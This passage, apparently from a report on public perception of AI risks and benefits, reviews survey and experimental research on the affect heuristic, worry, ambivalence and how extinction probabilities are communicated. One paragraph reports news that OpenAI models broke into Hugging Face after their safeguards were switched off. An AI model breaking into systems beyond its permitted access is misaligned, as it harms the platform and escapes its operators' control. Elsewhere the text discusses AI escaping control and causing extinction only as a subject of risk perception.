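The methods rarely give such different results on real data, but the size of the correlation does depend on which one is used. Among the unhurried students in Australia, the correlation across the items' average ratings was −0.62 after the researchers removed cigarettes and solar power as extreme cases. Within individual students it was −0.33, and between students rating the same item it was −0.12. The last correlation, by far the weakest, is the most relevant to whether a technology's enthusiasts see less danger in it than its critics do.

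### Germany: 71 scenarios

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) calculated the correlation for AI both across scenarios and across people. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them from Germany. Each participant rated 15 statements about AI in ten years' time, drawn at random from 71 that ranged from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity". They rated how likely each one was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it if it came true. The peer-reviewed version appeared in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

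Across the 71 statements, average risk and average benefit had a correlation of −0.52 for the public and −0.53 for the experts. This similarity suggests that much of the correlation comes from the statements themselves. Petrova (2026) reports in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the statements fell into two clusters: supportive systems such as health monitors, which both groups generally approved of, and autonomous systems that make political decisions or determine warfare. A list made up of these two clusters will produce an inverse relation even among people who consider risk and benefit separately. Brauner and colleagues add that their choice of topics may have exaggerated the relation.

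They also averaged each participant's 15 ratings and compared the participants with one another. This time the groups differed. The correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.64 for the public and −0.30 for the experts, and the margins of error did not overlap. Members of the German public who saw more risk in AI generally saw much less use in it, but this relationship was weak among the experts.

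The affect heuristic would predict this difference, since people who know the subject can rely on more than a feeling. Brauner and colleagues suggest a related cause, a wish for consistency, which is close to the retreat from ambivalence described at the start of this report. But the experts may also have disagreed more about AI's power and less about its control. They were also volunteers, and of the roughly 450 researchers contacted, 139 got past the survey's first page.

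The team then estimated how much perceived risk and perceived benefit each counted towards people's overall judgement. Every scale ran from −100 to +100.

| Change in rating | Public: change in overall verdict | Experts: change in overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points more benefit, same risk | +7.0 | +6.2 |
| 10 points more risk, same benefit | −3.6 | −2.0 |

On these figures, benefits counted about twice as much as risks for the public and about three times as much for the experts. The expected-utility examples showed that unequal weighting is not in itself a mistake. But reading these numbers as weights assumes that people judge risk and benefit first and then combine them into a verdict. Under the affect heuristic, the verdict comes first and the other two ratings follow from it. The numbers would then measure how strongly a general feeling colours each rating, not how people weighed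 risk against benefit. A single survey cannot show whether the verdict or the ratings came first.

The same difficulty affects earlier work. Schwesig and colleagues found in 2023 that people's willingness to use AI depended on how they saw the balance of risks and opportunities, and that this balance varied between fields such as medicine, transport and media. People could see the balance as favourable because they had compared the two carefully or because they simply liked the application.

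In the German data, the public rated "destroys humanity" at −43 on average when asked to suppose that it came true, which was less negative than their ratings for AI supervising their private lives (−51) and criminals misusing AI (−66). Likelihood should not affect these ratings, because the question told people to assume that each development had happened. Careless answers would pull all three averages towards zero, not just the one for "destroys humanity", though some respondents may have clicked near the middle because the idea of AI destroying humanity struck them as absurd. The ranking is consistent with people reporting how bad a phrase feels without considering how much would be lost. The experts also rated criminal misuse more negatively than the destruction of humanity, but only about 25 of them rated each statement.

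### How many people see a great deal of both

An American survey by Eom and colleagues found that 48.6% of respondents saw a high risk to society from AI and 25.5% saw a high benefit. The German correlation also helps narrow the range these figures leave open.

If Americans' views of AI's risks and benefits were unrelated, about 12% would see AI as both very risky and very beneficial. That share would fall to about 4% if the two views were as inversely related as they are among the German public and followed the usual bell-shaped pattern. This is a rough estimate, because the German figure comes from different questions asked in another country in early 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. It also uses averages over 15 ratings, which tend to give stronger correlations than single answers do.

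### China: trust alongside concern

A survey from China found almost no inverse relation between the perceived benefit and perceived risk of AI. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, published in January 2026, uses face-to-face interviews conducted in homes across 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025. The interviews produced 10,294 valid responses, and the main analysis covers the 6,617 people who did not answer "do not know" on the key questions. Among them, perceived benefit and perceived risk had a correlation of +0.065, which means the two were practically unrelated.

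The researchers also measured four kinds of trust in automated technology. People with a stronger "trusting stance", a general readiness to trust such systems, tended to perceive both more benefit and more risk. The researchers call this pattern "vigilant trust" and argue that people who are open to a technology pay more attention to it, so they notice its dangers as well as its advantages.

The effects of the trusting stance were very small. After the researchers controlled for the other kinds of trust and for knowledge of AI, each extra point of trusting stance on a seven-point scale went with 0.02 points more perceived benefit and 0.07 points more perceived risk. Each extra point of AI knowledge went with much larger increases, of 0.40 points in perceived benefit and 0.17 points in perceived risk. The results therefore give stronger support to the idea that informed people see more of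 both benefit and risk than to the idea that trusting people do. The researchers inferred vigilance from the pattern and did not measure it directly.

One of the four kinds of trust did fit the affect heuristic's prediction. People who believed that automated systems were benevolent, meaning that they act in users' interests, saw slightly more benefit and clearly less risk. This belief is probably the closest of the four to a warm feeling. But it is also a reasonable ground for expecting less harm, so even this result doesn't prove that feeling shaped people's estimates.

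Several features of the survey could have hidden an inverse relation. Both sets of questions asked respondents to agree or disagree with statements, and people who tend to agree with everything push the correlation upwards. The analysis left out more than a third of the valid responses because of "do not know" answers, and people who know little about AI may be the ones who rely most on feeling. The benefits were convenience, efficiency and lower costs, while the risks included lost jobs, invasion of privacy and biased algorithms. Someone can easily think that AI both saves time and threatens jobs.

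Respondents also had modest kinds of AI in mind. In the full sample, only 12% had heard of generative AI such as ChatGPT, while 63% had heard of household robots such as robot vacuum cleaners. Their answers are evidence that the inverse relation is not universal, but they are weak evidence of how people judge a technology that might cure most disease or kill everyone.

### What might weaken the inverse relation

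There is only weak evidence that more careful thought reduces the influence of feelings on judgments of risk and benefit, even though the affect heuristic is a mental shortcut. The time-pressure experiment was small and its main result was borderline, and the risk and benefit ratings of students who took their time were still inversely related.

A larger survey contradicts the idea. Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, asked 3,228 Swedes about pesticides, food additives, vaccines and two kinds of gene technology. They also measured how much each person enjoys thinking hard, and predicted that those who enjoy it most would show less of an inverse relation. Instead, those people showed a clear inverse relation, while perceived risk and benefit rose together among those who enjoy it least.

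These results are not good evidence that the second group weighed the two sides better. Participants rated five technologies on 16 questions each before they reached the thinking scale, and anyone who got bored and ticked similar numbers throughout would seem to find everything both risky and beneficial, or neither. People who like thinking may also have put more thought into building a consistent case for what they already believed. A weak or positive correlation is therefore not by itself a sign of good judgement, nor is a negative one proof of bias.

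Knowledge looks more promising, given the German experts and the better-informed respondents in China. But Sleboda and Lagerkvist describe the research on expertise in other fields as inconclusive, because some studies found that experts judge risks differently from the public and others found no difference. Neither AI survey has shown that teaching people about AI would change how they relate risk to benefit, since people who choose to learn about AI may already have differed from those who don't.

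In their American sample, Efendic and colleagues found a somewhat stronger inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit among people in a better mood, perhaps because people in a good mood are more willing to take mental shortcuts. Few participants were in a bad mood, so the comparison is limited.

The most useful test would be to give people information about risk and benefit together. Efendic and colleagues had such a group in their British study, with 192 participants, but left it out of the analysis because the method needs one rating that the text doesn't discuss. Their other results give a reason to try it. If AI resembles nuclear power in this respect, an article that covers only the danger of extinction will also lower readers' estimates of what AI could do for medicine, and one that covers only medicine will make extinction seem less likely. Some of that shift could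 be reasonable, since an AI that nobody can control is less likely to deliver cures. The rest would come from leaving out the other side, and a writer could counter it by including separate evidence on risk and benefit.

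## Whether attention to one side crowds out the other

People can hold sensible views about both the benefits and the dangers of AI and still think about only one of them. Tristan Harris's neighbour, whose business has a team of AI agents, may simply not think about rogue AI, rather than having decided that it is unlikely. If people can worry about or attend to only so much at once, an article about cures or about extinction also makes them think less about something else.

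### The finite pool of worry

In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer asked people whether they would rather have two bad events happen on the same day or on different days. People generally preferred to spread out large losses, as if each one used up a resource that took time to recover. The Association for Psychological Science credits the pair with the term "finite pool of worry", which now refers to the broader hypothesis that as worry about one risk rises, worry about others falls.

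Weber (2006) describes a test in which Argentine farmers made decisions about crops in two scenarios and rated, from 0 to 10, how much they worried about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and the price of crops. When the second scenario added a forecast of a bad season, the farmers worried more about the climate and less about politics, although nothing political had changed. Within each scenario, those who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of about −0.5. But Weber mentions no group that answered twice without seeing the forecast, so political worry might have dropped anyway. She also reports no fall in worry about the cost of supplies or the price of crops.

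For AI, the hypothesis implies that talk of extinction should lower concern about present harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Talk of benefits, such as a promised cure, doesn't use up worry, so it could lower concern about both extinction and present harms only if attention is limited too.

Weber describes one way this could happen. According to query theory, which she developed with Eric Johnson, people facing a choice first collect arguments for one option, and this makes arguments for the other harder to find. She and her colleagues found that people became much more willing to wait for a reward if they first had to list reasons for waiting. Someone who first thinks about how AI helps them might likewise think of few risks, even if they are able to worry more. The experiments were about delayed rewards, though, not technology.

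### Climate concern during the pandemic

The coronavirus pandemic was a better test because a huge new worry arrived almost everywhere at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, 2021).

The average answer did not detectably change on three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents had become slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

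Attention changed much more. The team also collected about 124 million British tweets, and the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Survey respondents still thought climate change was about as serious as before.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to the pandemic and worry about it grew, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Weber, a leading advocate of the hypothesis, co-wrote the paper.

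The evidence is mixed. Evensen and colleagues asked mainly how serious climate change was, and people could have kept judging it serious while worrying about it less. School strikes and the Australian wildfires, which came between the two surveys, may also have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, cite other studies, including one that found a small fall in climate concern in Norway and another that found a rise across several European countries. In their own survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023, 52% said the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49% were rather or very worried about suffering extreme weather within three years. There is no matching figure from before the invasion, so concern may once have been higher, but the war had not eliminated it.

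Harris's claim fits better with a limit on attention than with a limit on worry. A person could stop thinking about extinction without coming to believe it is less likely. This would be hard to detect in surveys, because asking about a danger brings it back to mind.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis on AI itself in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

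One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the tone similar across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. The second experiment dropped the capability rating because the researchers had come to think it mixed up likelihood and significance.

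The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average ratings. An empty cell means that the article gives no estimate.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
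| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so they adjusted their results. Three effects in the table remained clear after the adjustment, namely both increases in existential harm on the five-point scale and the increase in immediate harm in Study 1. The extinction headlines made extinction seem a more serious possibility and, if anything, made present harms seem more likely too. The affect heuristic would predict this. If a frightening headline makes people like AI less, all of its dangers should look larger.

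Only the −0.42 effect in Study 2 supports the idea of distraction. It narrowly missed the significance threshold after adjustment, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Even if the effect is real, participants may have been making a sensible comparison, since lost jobs do look less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

Study 3 was large enough for its finding of no effect to be informative. Its margins of error, calculated from the published estimates and P values, rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point ratings of immediate harm.

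Participants also thought existential harm less likely than immediate harm, but on average they rated the impact of both about the same, and they rated the impact of AI's benefits similarly. This result has more to do with numbing than with distraction, because it is what one would expect if people's responses stop growing once an outcome is large enough. The similar ratings could also reflect the scale, which stops at 10 and leaves little room above a serious harm, or the vagueness of the word "significant".

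*Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the study, says people are "much more worried" about present risks, but the ratings support only the narrower claim that people think present harms are more likely. In the release, Hoes fairly summarizes the study by saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

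Participants read five headlines and answered immediately, which is very different from following the news for months. The questionnaire also named each harm, so it could not show whether people would have thought of bias or job losses unprompted. The article does not estimate how the benefit headlines changed ratings of risk, or how headlines about present harms changed ratings of extinction. The first estimate would test Harris's claim directly. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could calculate both.

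### The distraction claim in politics and the press

Critics of extinction warnings have argued for years that the warnings draw attention away from real problems. *Nature* said in a June 2023 editorial, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The paper *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial. After Coxon's resignation, Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) listed fraud, deepfakes and the violation of artists' copyright among the problems that need urgent legislation. Ball cites the science policy researcher Jack Stilgoe, who thinks claims about existential threats may obscure such dangers, intentionally or not.

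Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against this claim as a description of individual opinion. But Ball is also writing about journalists, who have a fixed number of pages, and legislators, who have a fixed number of sitting days. A parliamentary debate about extinction must displace something else from the timetable. That could be a debate about deepfakes, but it could also be one about farm subsidies, in which case parliament would pay more attention to AI overall.

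The early record is mixed. In October 2023, after a spring and summer of extinction warnings, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that also covered fraud, bias, privacy and lost jobs. At the UK's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four discussions about risk dealt with dangers related to extinction, although the organisers said that other international bodies were already handling present harms. Arvind Narayanan, one of the computer scientists who reject extinction probabilities as a guide to policy, once argued that attention to extinction distracts from present harms. He has since said he was wrong about both individual opinion and the campaigns that try to influence governments.

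Politicians might also do only one thing about AI's risks. People who worry about a risk tend to take one protective step, feel better and stop, which Weber calls the single action bias. In the Argentine study, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or to sign up for crop insurance, though they may have had less need for a second protection. That reason would not apply to a government that passed a law on deepfakes and then ignored the risk of extinction, or did the opposite, because measures against one danger do little about the other.

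Ball makes a separate complaint that researchers could not test with ratings of concern. News reports said the OpenAI models that broke into the platform Hugging Face had "gone rogue". But the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that OpenAI's engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the system a route to the internet. A reader of such reports might become more worried about AI while blaming the company less.

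### The discomfort of having to choose

People may also drop one side because keeping both in view is unpleasant, though ambivalence does not always cause discomfort. In the first experiment of *Ambivalence and decisional conflict as a cause of psychological discomfort*, van Harreveld, Rutjens and colleagues varied whether participants were ambivalent about an issue and whether they had to take a side on it. Ambivalent participants showed greater physical arousal only when they had to choose. A second experiment traced this arousal to uncertainty about how the decision would turn out, and in a third, participants reported specific negative emotions.

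*The model of ambivalent choice and dissonant commitment* (Buttlar, Pauer and van Harreveld, 2025) describes an experiment that narrows the condition further. Participants read that a man called Bob was intelligent and dominant. Their facial muscle activity showed discomfort when they had to judge whether he would make a good collaborator, for which both traits matter, but not when they had to judge whether he could write a good research paper, for which his dominance is irrelevant.

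*The path of ambivalence* (Schneider, van Harreveld and colleagues, 2015) also links conflict to decisions, but by tracking mouse movements. When people judged topics positive or negative, their cursor strayed further towards the rejected answer if they felt ambivalent about the topic.

*The agony of ambivalence and ways to resolve it* (2009) introduced van Harreveld's model of ambivalence-induced discomfort, which describes two kinds of ways people escape that discomfort. People can ease the feeling without resolving the conflict, by putting off the decision or making somebody else responsible for it. In one experiment, participants had to decide whether to promote or fire a colleague, and those with mixed information were keener to delay and took longer to decide. People can also work on the conflict itself until one evaluation outweighs the other. This takes more effort, so they do it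 mainly when they have the motivation and mental energy.

People who try to resolve their ambivalence may not weigh both sides fairly. In a 2006 experiment on genetically modified food, Loran Nordgren, van Harreveld and Joop van der Pligt gave ambivalent participants a dummy pill. Those who expected the pill to relax them couldn't blame it for their discomfort, and their thoughts about the food became more one-sided than those of participants who expected it to make them tense. But ambivalence can also make people curious. Buttlar and colleagues cite research in which people who felt more torn about an issue wanted more information, especially if they knew little about it. Schneider and Schwarz (2017), in *Mixed feelings*, add that careful thought can deepen ambivalence, and that people sometimes embrace it instead of escaping it.

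Most people don't have to decide anything about AI as a whole. They make smaller decisions, such as whether to let a chatbot check a contract, which have little to do with whether AI could cure cancer or cause human extinction. Like participants judging Bob's research paper, they can hold both positive and negative views without discomfort. If van Harreveld's account is right, the urge to drop one side should be strongest among people who have to make a real choice, such as a legislator voting on a pause or a graduate deciding whether to accept a job at an AI company. A writer who ends an article by demanding that readers take a side could create the same pressure.

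### Reminders of death

A warning about extinction also reminds readers that they will die. According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s, people defend themselves against such reminders in two stages. They first push the thought away or tell themselves that death is a long way off. Later, when they are no longer thinking about death, they cling more tightly to the beliefs and groups that give their lives meaning. After reading Hubinger's estimate, an engineer might believe more strongly in progress, while an activist might become more distrustful of corporations.

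A 2010 review of 277 experiments found a sizeable average effect of thinking about death, with a correlation of 0.35. Large replications have provided much weaker support. In Many Labs 4, 17 laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment in which Americans wrote about either their own death or watching television, then judged the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. Thinking about death was expected to make participants favour the pro-American writer more, but it did not do so among the 1,550 participants who remained after exclusions, even in laboratories that had followed the original researchers' advice.

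Pyszczynski and two colleagues replied that the effect appeared when the analysis included only laboratories with enough participants. Other researchers then reanalysed the data under many rules for whom to include and found little support for the effect. A Norwegian team also failed to find it in 2022.

These failures concern the second stage, in which people retreat into their beliefs. It is still plausible that people avoid thinking about death, but explaining that requires no special theory, and it is not clear that they avoid the subject of extinction by AI. Coxon's post, for example, reached a very large audience.

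### Bengio's account of looking away

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helped found deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he describes overlooking the dangers of his field for most of a career that began in 1986. As AI spread into industry, he thought more about its effects on society, but concentrated on its potential benefits in areas such as drug discovery and climate change.

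In about 2019, Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which Stuart Russell argues that humanity could lose control of AI more capable than people. He understood the argument but had "not fully digested what it meant emotionally". He continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" from the possible catastrophe. In the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years. He also signed an open letter calling for more caution.

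He says the delay happened because the alternative was painful. Researchers want to believe that their work does good, so they brush the thought aside or find reassuring arguments. Even after changing his mind, he wrote that on some days he wished he could push these thoughts away again.

Psychologists would call this cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with something one has already done. In the model by Buttlar and colleagues, ambivalence comes before a decision and dissonance comes after it, when changing one's opinion is usually easier than reversing the decision. Bengio had committed himself to AI decades before he read Russell's book. However, a 2024 replication across 39 laboratories did not find that free choice increased opinion change, although free choice is central to many versions of the theory. Students who wrote an essay against their own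 opinion shifted towards the essay's position, but no more when they had felt free to refuse than when they had not.

Bengio may simply have changed his mind because the evidence changed. The AI systems of 2019 were weak, and he had respectable reasons for thinking the danger remote, so a person with no emotional stake might have shifted views as he did. His account describes how avoidance felt to one researcher in hindsight, but it cannot separate the effect of avoidance from that of the evidence. He does not claim to have escaped bias since, and he asks people on both sides to examine the feelings behind their certainty.

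### Personal benefits and abstract catastrophe

For people who don't work in AI, everyday use may draw more attention to the benefits than to the risks. Weber explains that people picture events close to them concretely and distant events abstractly, and that concrete pictures carry most of the emotion. Having a chatbot explain a medical letter this afternoon is a concrete, immediate benefit. Familiarity also tends to make a risk seem smaller. Weber's example is that technical experts see less danger in nuclear power than the public does, though experts differ from the public in knowledge as well as familiarity.

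Experience also misleads people because rare events seldom appear in a small sample. A person who has had a thousand harmless conversations with a chatbot has learned a good deal about its ordinary mistakes but nothing about a future system that could escape human control. Weber expected the public to stop neglecting climate change eventually, as people suffered its effects. People could learn a similar lesson from smaller AI accidents, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction.

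The difference in how easily people can picture benefits and risks is greatest between everyday benefits and extreme risks. The largest benefits are as remote as extinction, and a user who has lost work to AI has a concrete harm to think about. Using AI regularly might make its large benefits more believable, but they remain just as hard to picture.

### Joining a camp

Belonging to a group can lead people to focus on a technology's benefits or its risks before they have weighed both. Weber summarises an anthropological theory that each culture attends to some dangers and ignores others in ways that protect its way of life. Hierarchical groups tend to see new technology as an opportunity, while egalitarian groups tend to see it as a threat. A group also protects its members from ambivalence, which Buttlar and colleagues note can arise just from learning that others disagree with them.

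In a 2009 experiment, Dan Kahan and colleagues asked Americans about nanotechnology, a new technology that few of them knew much about. People with opposing cultural outlooks gave similar answers if they had received no information, but disagreed more if they had read the same balanced account of the technology's benefits and risks. If people respond to information about AI the same way, reading about both its benefits and its risks could lead some of them to pick one side.

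The wider public shows little sign so far of having sorted itself in this way. Flanders and Nungsari grouped people by their values and social position, and the groups differed little in how many called AI good for humanity. Camps probably matter more among the researchers, campaigners and investors who argue about AI in public. They can lose friends, funding or a job if they concede a point to the other side.

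## Conveying the size of a benefit or a risk

Even readers who haven't taken a side need to know how large a benefit or danger is, and the same estimate can sound alarming or trivial depending on its wording. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) includes the percentage but not the decade, so it could refer to the next few years or to the rest of history.

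Suppose the estimate is exactly 10% over ten years. The table gives five ways to express it.

| Wording | Calculation | Likely misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% over the next ten years | None | Readers remember the 10% and forget the ten years |
| About 1.05% a year | 1 − 0.9^(1/10) | The danger is the same every year |
| About 1 in 35,000 a day | 1 − 0.9^(1/3,652) | The danger is too small to matter |
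| One future in ten | 10 ÷ 100 | One person in ten will die |
| 820 million expected deaths | 10% × 8.2 billion people | Forecasters predict 820 million deaths |

### Time periods and expected deaths

If the yearly risk r is constant, the chance of surviving the decade is (1 − r)^10, which is 90% when r is about 1.05%. But Hubinger's estimate concerned future systems, so it doesn't support a constant rate. If there were no danger for the first five years and a constant danger for the next five, the same 90% chance of survival would mean a yearly risk of about 2.1% in those last five years.

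The figure of 1.05% is also falsely precise, because it has more digits than the judgement behind it supports. Hubinger gave a round number and called it a minimum, so "about 1% a year" is as exact as his estimate allows. Extra digits may also make a danger seem larger. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) reviewed 161 articles on presenting health probabilities to the public. They found one strong experiment in which more digits made a probability seem higher, though the effect did not grow steadily with each digit.

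The review contains little evidence on time periods. In one experiment, people judged a lifetime risk to be much higher than a ten-year risk, but the lifetime number was in fact higher. In another, describing a hazard as one case in 3,500 years made it seem less threatening. Until there is better evidence, it is sensible to keep the forecaster's time period and state any benefit over the same period.

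The figure of 820 million deaths is an average over possible futures. It comes from an estimated 10% chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people and a 90% chance that it doesn't wipe out humanity. A disaster certain to kill 820 million people would have the same expected deaths but leave more than seven billion survivors, so anyone who cares about later generations would think extinction much worse. Expected deaths are still useful for comparing the danger with a benefit measured in lives, as long as the writer also describes the two outcomes behind the average.

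### A benefit in the same units

About ten million people die of cancer each year, so if AI brought a complete cure five years sooner, it could avert up to 50 million deaths. The ten million is an estimate based on records, while the five years and the complete cure are assumptions. The true number of deaths averted would be lower, because no treatment reaches every patient at once and some of those cured would soon die of something else.

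The estimate for the cure also needs a probability. If AI had a 50% chance of bringing the cure, the expected benefit would be 25 million deaths averted. Comparing 820 million expected deaths with 50 million averted deaths adjusts the risk for uncertainty but not the benefit.

50 million is 0.6% of the world's population. By this measure, even if the cure were certain, it would be worth having only if AI raised the chance of extinction by less than 0.6 percentage points. Readers given this threshold can compare it with whatever probability they find believable.

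The threshold depends heavily on which benefit the writer chooses. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day covers all causes. If AI could end all these deaths five years earlier, it would avert about 310 million, and the threshold would rise to 3.8%.

The comparison also depends on the unit. Measured in deaths, the 10% risk is about 16 times as large as the cancer benefit. Measured in years of life, it would be about 33 times as large if each cured patient gained 20 years, because people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone centuries of healthy life, as in Bostrom's calculation, the benefit would be far larger than the risk. A writer should therefore explain the choice of unit, especially when a different unit would reverse the result.

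### Numbers that readers can place

Few people know whether 50 million averted deaths is a lot for a new technology. This matters because, as Hsee (1996) explains in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, people judging an option alone rely on features they can easily recognise as good or bad, even if other features are more important.

Hsee (1998) found that when people judged two dinner sets separately, they valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than one with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. When people saw the sets together, they preferred the larger one. Hsee's explanation was that anyone can tell that broken plates are bad, but few people know how many pieces a set should have. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many experiments with similar reversals and explained them the same way.

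Readers of an article about AI can easily tell that a cure is good and extinction is bad, but the number of deaths may mean little to them. A number has this problem if readers would react the same way to one ten times smaller. To convey the size of a 10% risk of extinction over the next decade, a writer could compare it with ordinary mortality. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years, or roughly 7.5% of today's population. The extinction risk would therefore more than double the average person's chance of dying in the next decade. The relative increase would be much greater for a 20-year-old and small for a 90-year-old.

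Comparing a risk with the chance of another event, such as a car accident or a different cancer, probably won't change how worried readers are. Ancker and colleagues looked at six findings on such comparisons, which generally made no difference to how likely or worrying the main event seemed. But readers can understand a number better without finding it more frightening, so this is a stronger objection to using comparisons to persuade than to using them to inform.

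Comparisons can also draw attention to the wrong thing. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) asks whether either joint or separate judgments of options are reliable. Seeing both dinner sets helps because the number of intact plates matters to the buyer. Comparing death tolls helps in the same way, but it could lead readers to overlook whether anyone consented to the risk or whether the survivors would still control their own future.

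### Percentages, frequencies and pictures

People react differently to "10%", "10 in 100" and "1 in 10", even though all three are the same probability. Ancker and colleagues examined 22 findings on the "1 in X" format, and in 16 of them it made a danger seem more likely or more worrying than other formats did. It is also one of the few formats with reasonable evidence that it affects what people do or intend to do.

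The reviewers found no difference between percentages and rates such as "10 in 100", but in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, perceived risk was 11 points higher for "x in 100" than for a percentage. It was 13 points higher for "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher for "1 in x". In both sources, the "1 in 10" format sounds worst. A writer who puts the danger at "one in ten" and the chance of a cure at "10%" therefore makes the danger seem larger, perhaps without meaning to.

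Describing the same estimate as a 90% chance of survival could make the danger seem smaller. In four of eight findings in the review, a bad event seemed more likely when people read the chance that it would happen than when they read the chance that it wouldn't. The other four showed no effect. Stating both percentages avoids choosing between them.

Health communicators often recommend natural frequencies. *Beyond Fracture Probability* uses the term for statements such as "X out of 100 people like you", which it describes as easier to understand than percentages. Ancker and colleagues reserve it for linked counts from one group, which help people work out how one probability depends on another. In an invented example for AI, someone builds superintelligence within ten years in 60 of 100 possible futures, and in 10 of those 60 it kills everyone. The overall risk is 10%, but the risk if someone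 builds it is one in six, and a government deciding whether to allow it needs the second figure.

For a disease, "100 people like you" refers to real patients whom doctors have followed. Nobody has observed 100 Earths, so "one future in ten" only illustrates how strongly a forecaster believes something, but it can give readers the impression that it is based on recorded outcomes.

This also affects pictures such as icon arrays, which usually show 100 human figures with some coloured in. Ten coloured figures would be right for a disease that kills a tenth of patients, but for a 10% risk of extinction they would depict a disaster that nine-tenths of humanity survives. An array of 100 globes, with ten coloured, would be more accurate.

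Icon arrays may help readers tell probabilities apart. In *Too Worried to Judge*, participants rated risks of 20% and 33% differently when they saw icons, but equivalently when they read frequencies. The icons also had more emotional impact. A review by Ancker and colleagues found that people think a risk is larger when a designer shows only the coloured icons. A bar on a scale from 0 to 100 may work just as well as an icon array. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* cites a survey in which people enrolled in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for those on low incomes, understood risks better from bar graphs than from icon arrays.

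Words alone are the least reliable way to convey how likely a benefit or risk is. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested 1,202 people and found that numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone. Two readers could agree that there is a "serious chance" of catastrophe while one means 1% and the other 40%.

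### Showing that experts disagree

Hubinger's estimate is one person's, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5%, but some researchers' very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Reporting only one of these figures can make the profession sound much calmer or much more alarmed, so it is better to say that about half gave 5% or less and some gave far more.

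It also matters who answered. The 2026 paper's researchers put a similar question to people attending a public event at Harvard, and the median answer before the event began was around 50%. Those people had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the survey, when AI was considerably more advanced.

Risk estimates over different periods can't be compared without adjustment. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey used four versions of the question, including one about the next 100 years. Three gave a median of 5% and one gave 10%. At a constant yearly rate, a 5% risk over a century is a risk of about 0.5% over a decade, so Hubinger's 10% is about twenty times as high, although it is only twice the unadjusted 5%. The gap would be smaller if the researchers surveyed expected most of the danger to come in the next few years.

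The outcomes also differ. People could survive permanent disempowerment, so multiplying the survey's 5% by the world's population would not give the expected number of deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people include different outcomes in "doom", the usual shorthand for an AI catastrophe, and that no standard method exists for calculating its probability.

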